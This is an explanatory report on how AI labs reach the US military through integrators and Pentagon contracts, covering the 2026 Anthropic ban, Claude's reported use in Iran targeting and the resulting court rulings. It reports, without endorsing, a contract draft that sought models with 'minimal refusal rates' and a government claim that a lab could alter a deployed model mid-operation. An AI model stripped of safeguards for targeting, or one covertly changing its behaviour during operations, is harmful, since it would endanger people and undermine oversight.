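Meta's partnership with Anduril is mainly about hardware. On May 29, 2025, the companies announced that they would build headsets to help soldiers see the battlefield and control autonomous machines. According to the announcement in ASDNews, *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025), the headsets would connect to Lattice, and private money had funded the work. Meta would contribute components and technology it had developed for consumers. The announcement mentioned Meta's Llama models only as background.

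Anduril had taken over the Army's headset program from Microsoft earlier that year. The Army once expected the program to be worth up to $22 billion, but soldiers complained that Microsoft's devices were heavy and made them nauseous. The Army then started a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, and hired Anduril, Rivet and Elbit Systems of America to build competing prototypes.

By August 2026, Anduril had tested a first version with Army Rangers, using glasses it developed with Meta and Oakley. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reported that Anduril had supplied units in the "low hundreds", but still owned them and had not formally delivered them. Anduril is redesigning the night-vision part and will deliver 170 prototypes of the new version. Testing is due to start in early 2027. The Army could choose a winner and order production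 in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, more than two years after the partnership began.

No frontier model is known to be part of the required product. Quay Barnett, who runs Anduril's soldier systems business, said frontier models worn on the body could do much more than the Army originally asked for. Anduril is paying for related work, such as voice activation, out of its own research budget.

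Meta's Llama models also reach the military, but under a looser arrangement, because Meta publishes the weights and partners can adapt the models themselves. Palantir and Anduril are both partners for the defense version of the Llama license, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website. Another partner, Scale AI, used Llama 3 to build Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyze an opponent's weaknesses.

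### Comparing the two channels

| Partnership | Who runs the model | Who holds the military contract | Known results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Palantir (August 2024) | Microsoft, in its classified clouds | Not specified | No confirmed wide use |
| Anthropic, Palantir and AWS (November 2024) | Palantir, on AWS | Palantir, for Maven | Wide classified use until the 2026 ban |
| OpenAI and Anduril (December 2024) | Not announced | Anduril, for counter-drone systems | No announced product |
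| Anthropic, Palantir and Google Cloud (April 2025) | Palantir, on Google Cloud | Not specified | Number of users unknown |
| Meta and Anduril (May 2025) | No frontier model announced | Anduril, for headset prototypes | Test units that Anduril owns |

After a lab has supplied a model and helped install it, Palantir needs very little from the lab except new versions, without which the model becomes outdated. Palantir's own engineers, and military users working with its building tools, write the prompts and connect the data. One of those tools, Maven Agent Studio, lets users set up assistants that draw on their organization's information. A lab may also send its own engineers, as Anthropic did, but Palantir doesn't need many of them.

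Supplying a model through Anduril takes more work than through Palantir. If the model has to work near weapons, on small computers and under jamming, model experts have to work with weapons experts. A lab that keeps its weights private must make the deeper changes itself or give Anduril special access. This probably helps explain why Anduril's partnerships have moved more slowly, although the headset has also had ordinary engineering problems, from weight to night vision.

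### What integrators change for conversion

Of the steps in wartime conversion, integrators shorten installation the most. In a sudden war, Palantir could offer a new model to tens of thousands of people who already have accounts, connected data and some training, while a lab working alone would start without any of these. The unclassified GenAI.mil portal has far more users, but Palantir's Maven connects models to intelligence data and military operations.

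Integrators can also reduce the work that a lab's staff must do. In the first weeks, fifty Palantir engineers who know Maven could be more useful than fifty researchers who train models, and the researchers could keep working on the next model. This wouldn't apply to weapons, because the integrator may need the lab's specialists when other military projects need them too.

Integrators don't add compute. If a war multiplied requests, Palantir would need more chips in classified data centers, and an integrator that makes a model easy to use could run out of capacity sooner.

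Each lab also loses bargaining power when another lab's model can replace its own. Anthropic was the Pentagon's only supplier of language models inside Maven, which made its removal difficult, but the Pentagon could still get the system without the lab. With several models available in the system, one lab's refusal would matter less to the military. A joint refusal by all the leading labs would matter more, because the channel still needs at least one willing lab with a good enough model, or an open model that Palantir can improve.

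Some of the military's dependence on the labs shifts to the integrators. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, with its own place in the long-term budget, and it requested $2.3 billion for fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related battle-management system. In June the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data system for its new command network, which is built on Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months, but replacing Palantir would also mean reconnecting the data sources and retraining the users.

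## What do the Pentagon's contracts require of the labs?

A lab that reaches the military through an integrator may have few direct dealings with the Pentagon. Since mid-2025, four labs have also had their own agreements with the department. Those agreements matter for conversion because the Pentagon doesn't have to negotiate in wartime for anything a lab has already promised in writing.

### The July 2025 agreements

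In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted to use the labs' "technology and talent" to develop AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work. OpenAI's agreement had already started on June 16.

All four are other transaction agreements, flexible contracts for prototypes that are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contracting records, lists OpenAI's as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards. Large defense suppliers often have to follow those standards when they charge costs to the government, and few software companies keep their books that way. The Pentagon also pays the labs fixed amounts for agreed work instead of reimbursing their costs.

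By law, the Pentagon can follow this type of agreement with a production contract for the same company, without holding another competition, if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds. HigherGov lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements as competitively awarded. In a war, the Pentagon could therefore quickly turn a small trial into a large order, although it would still need money from Congress.

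OpenAI's agreement began with a one-year term, but the Pentagon later extended it to June 2027. Records for Anthropic's agreement and the apparent xAI award already listed a two-year term in August 2025. The Pentagon's award notices, however, estimated that work under the agreements would finish in July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) described OpenAI's deal as a one-year contract.

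### What the Pentagon has committed

The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to each lab, an amount called an obligation. That is about 1% of the $200 million ceiling, which press reports usually gave as the size of each deal.

| Lab | Company on the award | Term | Obligated | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 2025 to June 2027 | $1,999,999 | March 2026 |
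| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | July 2025 to July 2027 | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | Estimated completion July 2026 | $1,999,998 | At award |
| xAI (apparently) | AIQ Phase LLC | July 2025 to July 2027 | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |

Google's figures come from the award notice that EnvZone republished. The last row relies on the inference that the award HigherGov lists for AIQ Phase LLC is xAI's. The listing doesn't mention xAI, but the Pentagon numbered the four agreements consecutively, the other three went to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and CDAO named xAI as the fourth winner.

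OpenAI's row has the most recent figure. By the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and expanded it to cover classified networks, but had added only one dollar to the obligation. The Pentagon may be paying for the classified work through another contract, or through a budget that doesn't appear in public records. OpenAI may also have accepted very little money to win a large customer. The figures for Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from the first weeks of their agreements and leave out anything the Pentagon committed later.

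OpenAI has earned more from a contract that attracted much less attention. In October 2025, US Cyber Command awarded it a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" and obligated all $3.5 million at once. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, called this OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. He attributed the lack of coverage partly to the contract's legal form, an other transaction agreement. USAspending, the government's main public spending site, omits these agreements, and the database that includes them now requires users to log in. Totals of the labs' military income based on public records are therefore probably too low.

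### What the labs agreed to do

The best evidence of what the labs promised comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their amendments. The legal group has posted the documents on its website, but the government redacted large parts of many of them.

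The labs' main task is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." Possible uses include combat, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. The wording would cover almost anything the military might want from a language model.

All four labs also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may brief a lab on its missions and the threats it faces, share its plans for adopting AI, and provide benchmark datasets, which are test problems with known answers used to measure a model's accuracy. In return, the labs provide access to their best language models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models perform and what future models may be able to do. Google also agreed to inform the Pentagon about how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified meetings.

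Some of the work resembles teaching. Engineers and policy experts from all four labs are to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. Google is to lead seminars on the responsible use of AI, and the labs also give presentations at technical meetings.

The labs must also forecast the risks of their own products. The Pentagon explains, in language common to the contracts, that the labs know what the next models will be able to do and can help it "avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In her view, the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have focused on risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. She wanted independent assessors to make the forecasts instead.

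Before a model's release, the lab has tested it more thoroughly than anyone else, so the Pentagon would lose useful warnings if it stopped asking for forecasts. But a lab that hopes to sell the model has reason to play down a fault that would delay the sale. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by having its own testers check the forecasts.

The contracts call for closer cooperation than an ordinary software sale, and they name autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity as areas for refining the models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, said the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The money suggests a small effort, however, since the initial obligation would pay for only four engineers for one year if each cost a lab $500,000. The labs could have spent more of their own money,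 but the released documents don't show how many people worked on the prototypes.

These promises would help conversion mainly by shortening the time people need to learn about each other's work. In the first week of a war, a lab could start useful work sooner if its engineers had already seen the military's test problems and met its planners. But briefings and exercises don't get a model installed on a network or chips set aside.

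### The disputed clause on refusals

Labs train their models to refuse some requests. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Such refusals would make a model useless for much military work, and one of the released documents concerns them directly.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described an amended version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models," which the document defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates." Khlaaf thought this probably meant few safeguards or none.

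OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause took effect. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Unlike Evans's denial, Bliss's leaves open whether an earlier contract contained the phrase.

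The Intercept had reasons to believe the document was the final version. It had asked only for signed contracts, and the pages weren't marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the disputed text was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days later said it wasn't the final version. He promised to provide the correct document but gave no date.

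The February 6 signature proves that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but not which wording it accepted. OpenAI's denial of the clause is fairly believable, because the Pentagon might later have to release the clause in court, so a false denial would be a considerable risk. However, neither side had produced the final text when The Intercept published its article in September.

Evans's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a model. The classified amendment of February 27 also has a Mission Models section, but the government blacked out all of the section's text. OpenAI therefore probably still supplies a special version for national security, whatever its refusal rate.

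Anthropic also adapted a model, Claude Gov, for the military. The commentator Zvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it handled classified material better than the ordinary Claude but still refused some requests. Separate programs, called classifiers, could block a request or flag it for later review. Zvi relied on public and private sources without seeing the contract, and he sided firmly with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, so his account warrants some caution.

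Building a custom military model before a war would speed up conversion, because the lab would already have done most of the work of retraining its consumer model, testing it and deciding what it should refuse. Otherwise, it would have to do all of that under pressure once the war began.

### GenAI.mil

The labs' models reach far more military users through general chatbots than through the prototypes. When CDAO announced the July 2025 agreements, it already offered language models to headquarters staff through an Army service run by the company Ask Sage and to others through data platforms such as Maven. GenAI.mil followed in December.

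By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used the portal, nearly half of a workforce of about three million. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the portal is appealing because the Pentagon is a "world of paper." Much of the work there is filling out forms and formatting briefing notes, which chatbots do well. She also said the department needs to train people to recognize automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

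Like Maven, the portal is valuable for conversion because of the accounts and habits it has created. A clerk who already uses a chatbot to draft supply requests could use it for many more in the first week of a war. But the portal handles data only up to Level 5, so it couldn't take on secret work.

The labs' promises about the portal's capacity aren't public. If "tens of millions" of prompts in five months means 50 million, the department sent about 330,000 a day. A tenfold increase would be 3.3 million a day, which a large lab might manage if requests stayed short and users didn't rely heavily on agents.

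### The step to classified networks

In early 2026 the Pentagon began to extend its agreements to secret and top secret work. Anthropic refused its version as part of the dispute over its two limits. Among the other labs, xAI agreed first. Warren (2026) cited a February 23 Axios report that xAI had reached a deal to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. OpenAI's amendment for classified networks followed on February 27, only three weeks after P00003 was signed on February 6, because the Pentagon and OpenAI could change an existing agreement instead of writing a new one.

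The next day, OpenAI published some of its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. A clause quoted there requires any handling of private information for intelligence to comply with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws. The military may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities." It also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit. OpenAI promised to send engineers with security clearances and to keep cleared safety researchers involved.

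The published clauses mostly repeat the Pentagon's existing duties. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" seems to let the Pentagon's lawyers decide what is legal, as "any lawful use" does. The Intercept concluded that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI disagrees, and Evans said the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

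OpenAI revised the surveillance wording on March 2, after public criticism. SiliconANGLE noted an Axios report the next day that the two sides hadn't formally signed the revision, so the published terms may have differed from the signed contract, at least for a while. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon whether OpenAI's terms in May were still those of February 28 and requested the full text of every agreement.

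The government also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for xAI and Google. That may be only because the government hadn't released those companies' classified agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's 2025 contract covered classified networks. Zvi wrote that it did, and that it banned mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the decision to kill. The Intercept described classified use as the subject of the follow-up deal that Anthropic refused. Both could be partly right, since Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir under a separate contract.

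TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the Pentagon's May 1, 2026 agreements with eight companies cover Levels 6 and 7, and that those with SpaceX and OpenAI built on preliminary deals. Michael said the department now had several suppliers of both open and proprietary models.

The eight companies' agreements may involve quite different commitments. A spokeswoman for Reflection described its deal as a "shared understanding" and a first step, and the start-up hadn't released a model at the time. DefenseScoop couldn't establish which of the eight were already authorized to run their products on the classified networks, and the Pentagon didn't answer its questions. Warren asked whether all eight had accepted the same terms.

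For conversion, an agreement with a company that has no finished model saves the time needed to negotiate and little else.

### Is there a wartime clause?

Neither the Pentagon's announcements nor The Intercept's two articles on the released contracts mention any wartime commitment by the labs. Such a commitment could be a promise to provide extra capacity in an emergency, give military requests priority on a lab's chips, or keep supplying its model throughout a war.

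The Pentagon's standard purchasing rules include a surge option, which allows it to increase an order by a set percentage or demand faster delivery. Ordinary procurement rules mostly don't apply to other transaction agreements, so the labs' contracts would include this option only if both sides chose to add it. A useful surge option for AI would have to specify how many chips the lab must provide, how soon, at what price and for how long. It would also have to specify whether the lab may slow its commercial service or training runs to free the chips.

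The redacted parts of the contracts could contain a clause the public doesn't know about. As the prototype work expanded, the Pentagon added deliverables, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The public also hasn't seen the May agreements, in which the companies promised unspecified "resources" for classified networks.

The original July agreements are unlikely to include a surge clause, because no lab would sensibly reserve thousands of chips in return for $2 million. The later classified agreements are more likely to include one, but a promise of "resources" in them could mean just a few engineers and enough chips to run one copy of a model.

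If the contracts don't guarantee the Pentagon extra computing capacity in a sudden war, it could negotiate for that capacity, rent it from cloud companies, or use its legal powers to put its orders ahead of other customers'.

The government may soon get more information about the labs, though mainly about their security. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make large AI contractors report to the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights, how they protect them, and any worrying behavior by their models. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

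The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. If "worth" means the contract ceiling, all four labs awarded deals in July 2025 would probably be covered. If it means the money obligated so far, none would be, according to public records. As Vincent describes it, the bill wouldn't require the companies to report how much computing power they could supply in an emergency.

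### What the money means to the labs

If the Pentagon spent a full $200 million over two years, the lab would receive $100 million a year. Poulson cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $19 billion in March 2026, and $100 million would be about 0.5% of that. One source told Reuters that the rate was above $65 billion by the end of July, which would reduce the share to about 0.15%. At that rate, Anthropic would take in the $2 million that the Pentagon initially committed in about 16 minutes. Both revenue figures are projected from recent sales, not audited annual results.

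A contract worth $100 million a year would be 1% or more of revenue only for a lab that earns $10 billion a year or less. OpenAI and Google earn far more than that. The sum might have been significant for xAI on its own in 2025, but xAI is now part of a much larger company.

The July agreements could pay for a useful military service, but not for a large share of a lab's computing power. If one AI chip rents for $3 an hour, a year's use costs about $26,000. At that price, the full $100 million would rent about 3,800 chips for a year, and the initial $2 million would rent about 76. A lab uses tens of thousands to train a large model.

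Sums this small give the Pentagon little financial leverage over the largest labs, because losing the contract would barely affect their revenue. They also give a lab no commercial reason to keep spare capacity for the military. In a war, though, the Pentagon could offer far more. Its annual budget is close to $1 trillion, and 1% of that, about $10 billion, would equal 15% of Anthropic's reported revenue rate in July.

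## What happened in 2026 when a war and a dispute tested the ties?

In late February 2026 the government broke with Anthropic, whose Claude was then the only AI model in use on the military's classified systems. A day later the United States attacked Iran, so the Pentagon had to replace the model while fighting a war. The timeline of that replacement is the best evidence so far of how quickly the military can install a lab's model when it has a pressing reason. There is much less evidence on compute and staff.

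### From a contract dispute to a ban

Anthropic took a long time to get onto the classified networks. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's August 27 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the military began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

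The dispute started in fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from December to March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another supplier.

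At that point the Pentagon had no replacement for Claude ready. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), published on February 19, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified systems. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. One official also saw a benefit in the fight because it set the tone for negotiations with the other three labs.

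Most of the following dates come from Lin's ruling.

- February 24: Hegseth meets Amodei. He praises Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and calls Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gives the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refuses, he will designate it a supply chain risk, or he may use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
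- February 26: Amodei refuses in a public statement.
- February 27: At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announces the designation. OpenAI amends its contract the same day to cover classified networks.
- February 28: The United States and Israel attack Iran.
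- March 3: Hegseth signs the formal designation. Anthropic receives the letter a day later.
- March 5: The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems within 180 days, or by September 1.

The two sides kept negotiating through most of this. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* quotes a source who said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted his announcement. The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers. If that single unnamed source was right, the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of the use that worried Amodei, even though its spokesman had said it had no interest in mass surveillance. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed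 the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's February 27 post also reached well beyond military systems, barring every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft are military contractors, so a literal reading would have stopped them from renting servers to Anthropic. The formal letter was much narrower. Amodei said it covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. If the broader ban had held, it could have threatened a lab's access to compute without the government seizing any chips.

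### Claude in Iran and Venezuela

Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and Hegseth's post said Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime. Many headlines were therefore a little misleading when they described the military as using Claude in Iran in defiance of the ban.

Most of what the public knows about this use comes from unnamed sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles before and during the first strikes, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Financial Express' *Did US Military use Anthropic Claude AI in Iran strikes*. Straight Arrow News' *Anthropic tries to repair Pentagon ties after AI used in Iran war* reported that two people familiar with the military's AI programs had confirmed to CBS News that Claude was used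 in the strikes. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, which includes Claude, produced precise coordinates for missile strikes and ranked the targets by importance, according to Futurism's *Killer Claude*.

These accounts agree, but the newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people. The best on-the-record support comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), published March 17, he discussed how long it would take to begin moving off the Anthropic products the military was using in its Iran operations.

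Claude's share of the targeting is harder to establish. Most of Maven's targeting tools are older than its language model, so a coordinate from Maven didn't necessarily come from Claude. A BBC report, which TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* summarized in Polish, described a more modest role in which Claude and other language models helped analysts identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

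Anthropic may know very little about what Claude did. In June Amodei said he didn't know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Lin found that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts or the risk scores Claude Gov records for them, which makes Amodei's answer plausible. His answer is therefore not evidence of whether Claude was involved. The Pentagon and Palantir are better placed to find out.

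The evidence is even weaker for the January 2026 operation in which US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported, without citing a source, that the military had used Claude, and the Journal had reported the same. Neither account, at least as others have retold it, explains what the model did.

Michael gave the court one piece of indirect evidence, a comment he said an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a vendor of operational software, questioning the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Lin named neither the operation nor the vendor. The description fits the Maduro raid and Palantir, but that is an inference. Lin noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before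 the ban that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the comment as a reason for calling Anthropic a risk.

### How long the replacement took

Stanley said on March 17 that the Pentagon would need more than a month just to start the transition. That was longer than the 30 days Hegseth's January strategy allowed for putting a newly released model into use.

On June 8, 95 days after the removal order, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On September 10, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Michael gave Vincent and other reporters his estimate of 90%. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

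The Pentagon said on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC reported the announcement in an article that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carries the same statement from a spokesperson. The removal took seven months, well short of the 18 that some users had feared in March.

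Michael also dated Maven's switch to months before September. If he and Stanley were both right, it happened between late April and midsummer, roughly two to five months after the order. But multiple people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and several described Claude as part of Maven. Michael may have meant that Maven's main workflows had switched while Claude remained available for some tasks. The BBC's sources may also have been describing Maven as it was earlier in the year. Some of those sources were contractors who, like Michael, may have had interests of their own.

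Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster than the Pentagon. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended it on a shared AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. These agencies could switch off a service or block a website, and they didn't need a replacement, whereas the Pentagon did.

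Former Pentagon adviser Lauren Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are not "plug and play". She had earlier told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office inside the Pentagon takes months. Staff have to remove each connection to the old model separately. Models also make different kinds of mistakes, so an analyst who has learned when to distrust Claude has to relearn this with ChatGPT.

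Michael's 90% is hard to interpret because he didn't say what it was a percentage of. If the Pentagon had 100 classified systems using Claude, and the 90 smallest had switched but the ten largest had not, he could truthfully have said 90% even if most daily requests still went to Claude. The figure also doesn't measure how well the new models performed, or how many people had stopped using AI for a task because their old workflow no longer worked.

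The military also never had to do without a language model, since Claude stayed available while engineers tested the others, so the episode was a fairly mild test. If a lab withdrew its model overnight, or an enemy destroyed the data center running it, the same timetable would leave the military without a model for weeks or months. But the Pentagon might have moved faster if it had faced such a gap, because people fighting a war had little reason to hurry while Claude still worked.

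Seven months is also the time needed to replace one contractor with others in a system that was already running, which is easier than starting from nothing. A lab that had neither a facility clearance nor a partner to host its model when a war began would face the vetting that took Anthropic 18 months, although officials could presumably shorten it in an emergency.

### The substitutes and the exception for Mythos

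Opinions of the replacements are mixed, and some concern different systems. Michael's praise for ChatGPT and Grok was about Maven, which runs on classified networks. The officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent described GenAI.mil. One now refuses to see any staff work that hasn't gone through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn. Another, the one who gets more done with a private Claude subscription, warned the department not to "oversell where we are in the AI journey".

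People had been less confident before the switch. A former senior defense official told the BBC that when Hegseth gave the order, there was concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. In February, Axios' sources doubted that Grok would be a like-for-like replacement. By October, two people familiar with the department's AI use said OpenAI's tools had spread in some military departments. Michael saw a reason to have several models regardless of the dispute, since a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals.

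A fair comparison would give the same analysts the same tasks with each model and score the results. Without one, it isn't possible to tell whether users preferred ChatGPT because it was better than Claude or because it was several months newer.

The government was least willing to give up Mythos, a new Anthropic model with no obvious substitute. On April 7, a month after the removal order, Anthropic announced that it would release Mythos to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began deploying Mythos, and the White House Office of Management and Budget began setting up rules for other agencies to use it. One of the BBC's sources said that department employees kept using Claude, including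 Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

Lin thought this made it hard to believe that officials really feared sabotage. It also suggests that a lab's bargaining power in a wartime conversion depends more on whether rivals have a comparable model than on its contracts. Anthropic could not keep its place in Maven, where other models could do the work, but parts of the government came back to it within weeks for Mythos.

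### The court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged him in two courts on March 9. It sued in federal court in San Francisco over the designation under Section 3252, a procurement law specific to the Pentagon. It also petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), a broader 2018 law.

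The two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
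| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, 2 to 1, September 25 |

Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the wider federal ban from Lin in San Francisco in late March, but on April 8 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court supervision of the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Anthropic had argued that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

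In her August ruling, Lin found very little evidence for the government's position. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, but the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic has no such access. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't reach, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and the cloud providers must test a new version before it entirely replaces the old one. By the end of the case, the government had backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

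That left the Pentagon's claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which it based partly on the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that punishing the company for its criticism violated the First Amendment, and that the government should have given it a chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth hadn't followed the law's procedures, as officials conceded, and that the law didn't allow him to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. She didn't question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. Anthropic lost its separation of powers claim, and Lin ruled for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps.

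The appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September, Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulated" neutrally, so the supplier's effect on what the product does mattered, but its motives did not.

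Katsas pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and to the disagreement over its use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his view that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". He found no retaliation because he thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority excused the lack of advance process partly because the Iran war began within days.

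The two courts also treated the technical facts differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits on military use of Claude as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Katsas thought Anthropic could enforce them through training. His view has some merit, because a refusal trained into a model before delivery remains after the lab loses access. Testing might also miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But the refusals that Lin discussed are weak evidence about Claude Gov. They came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

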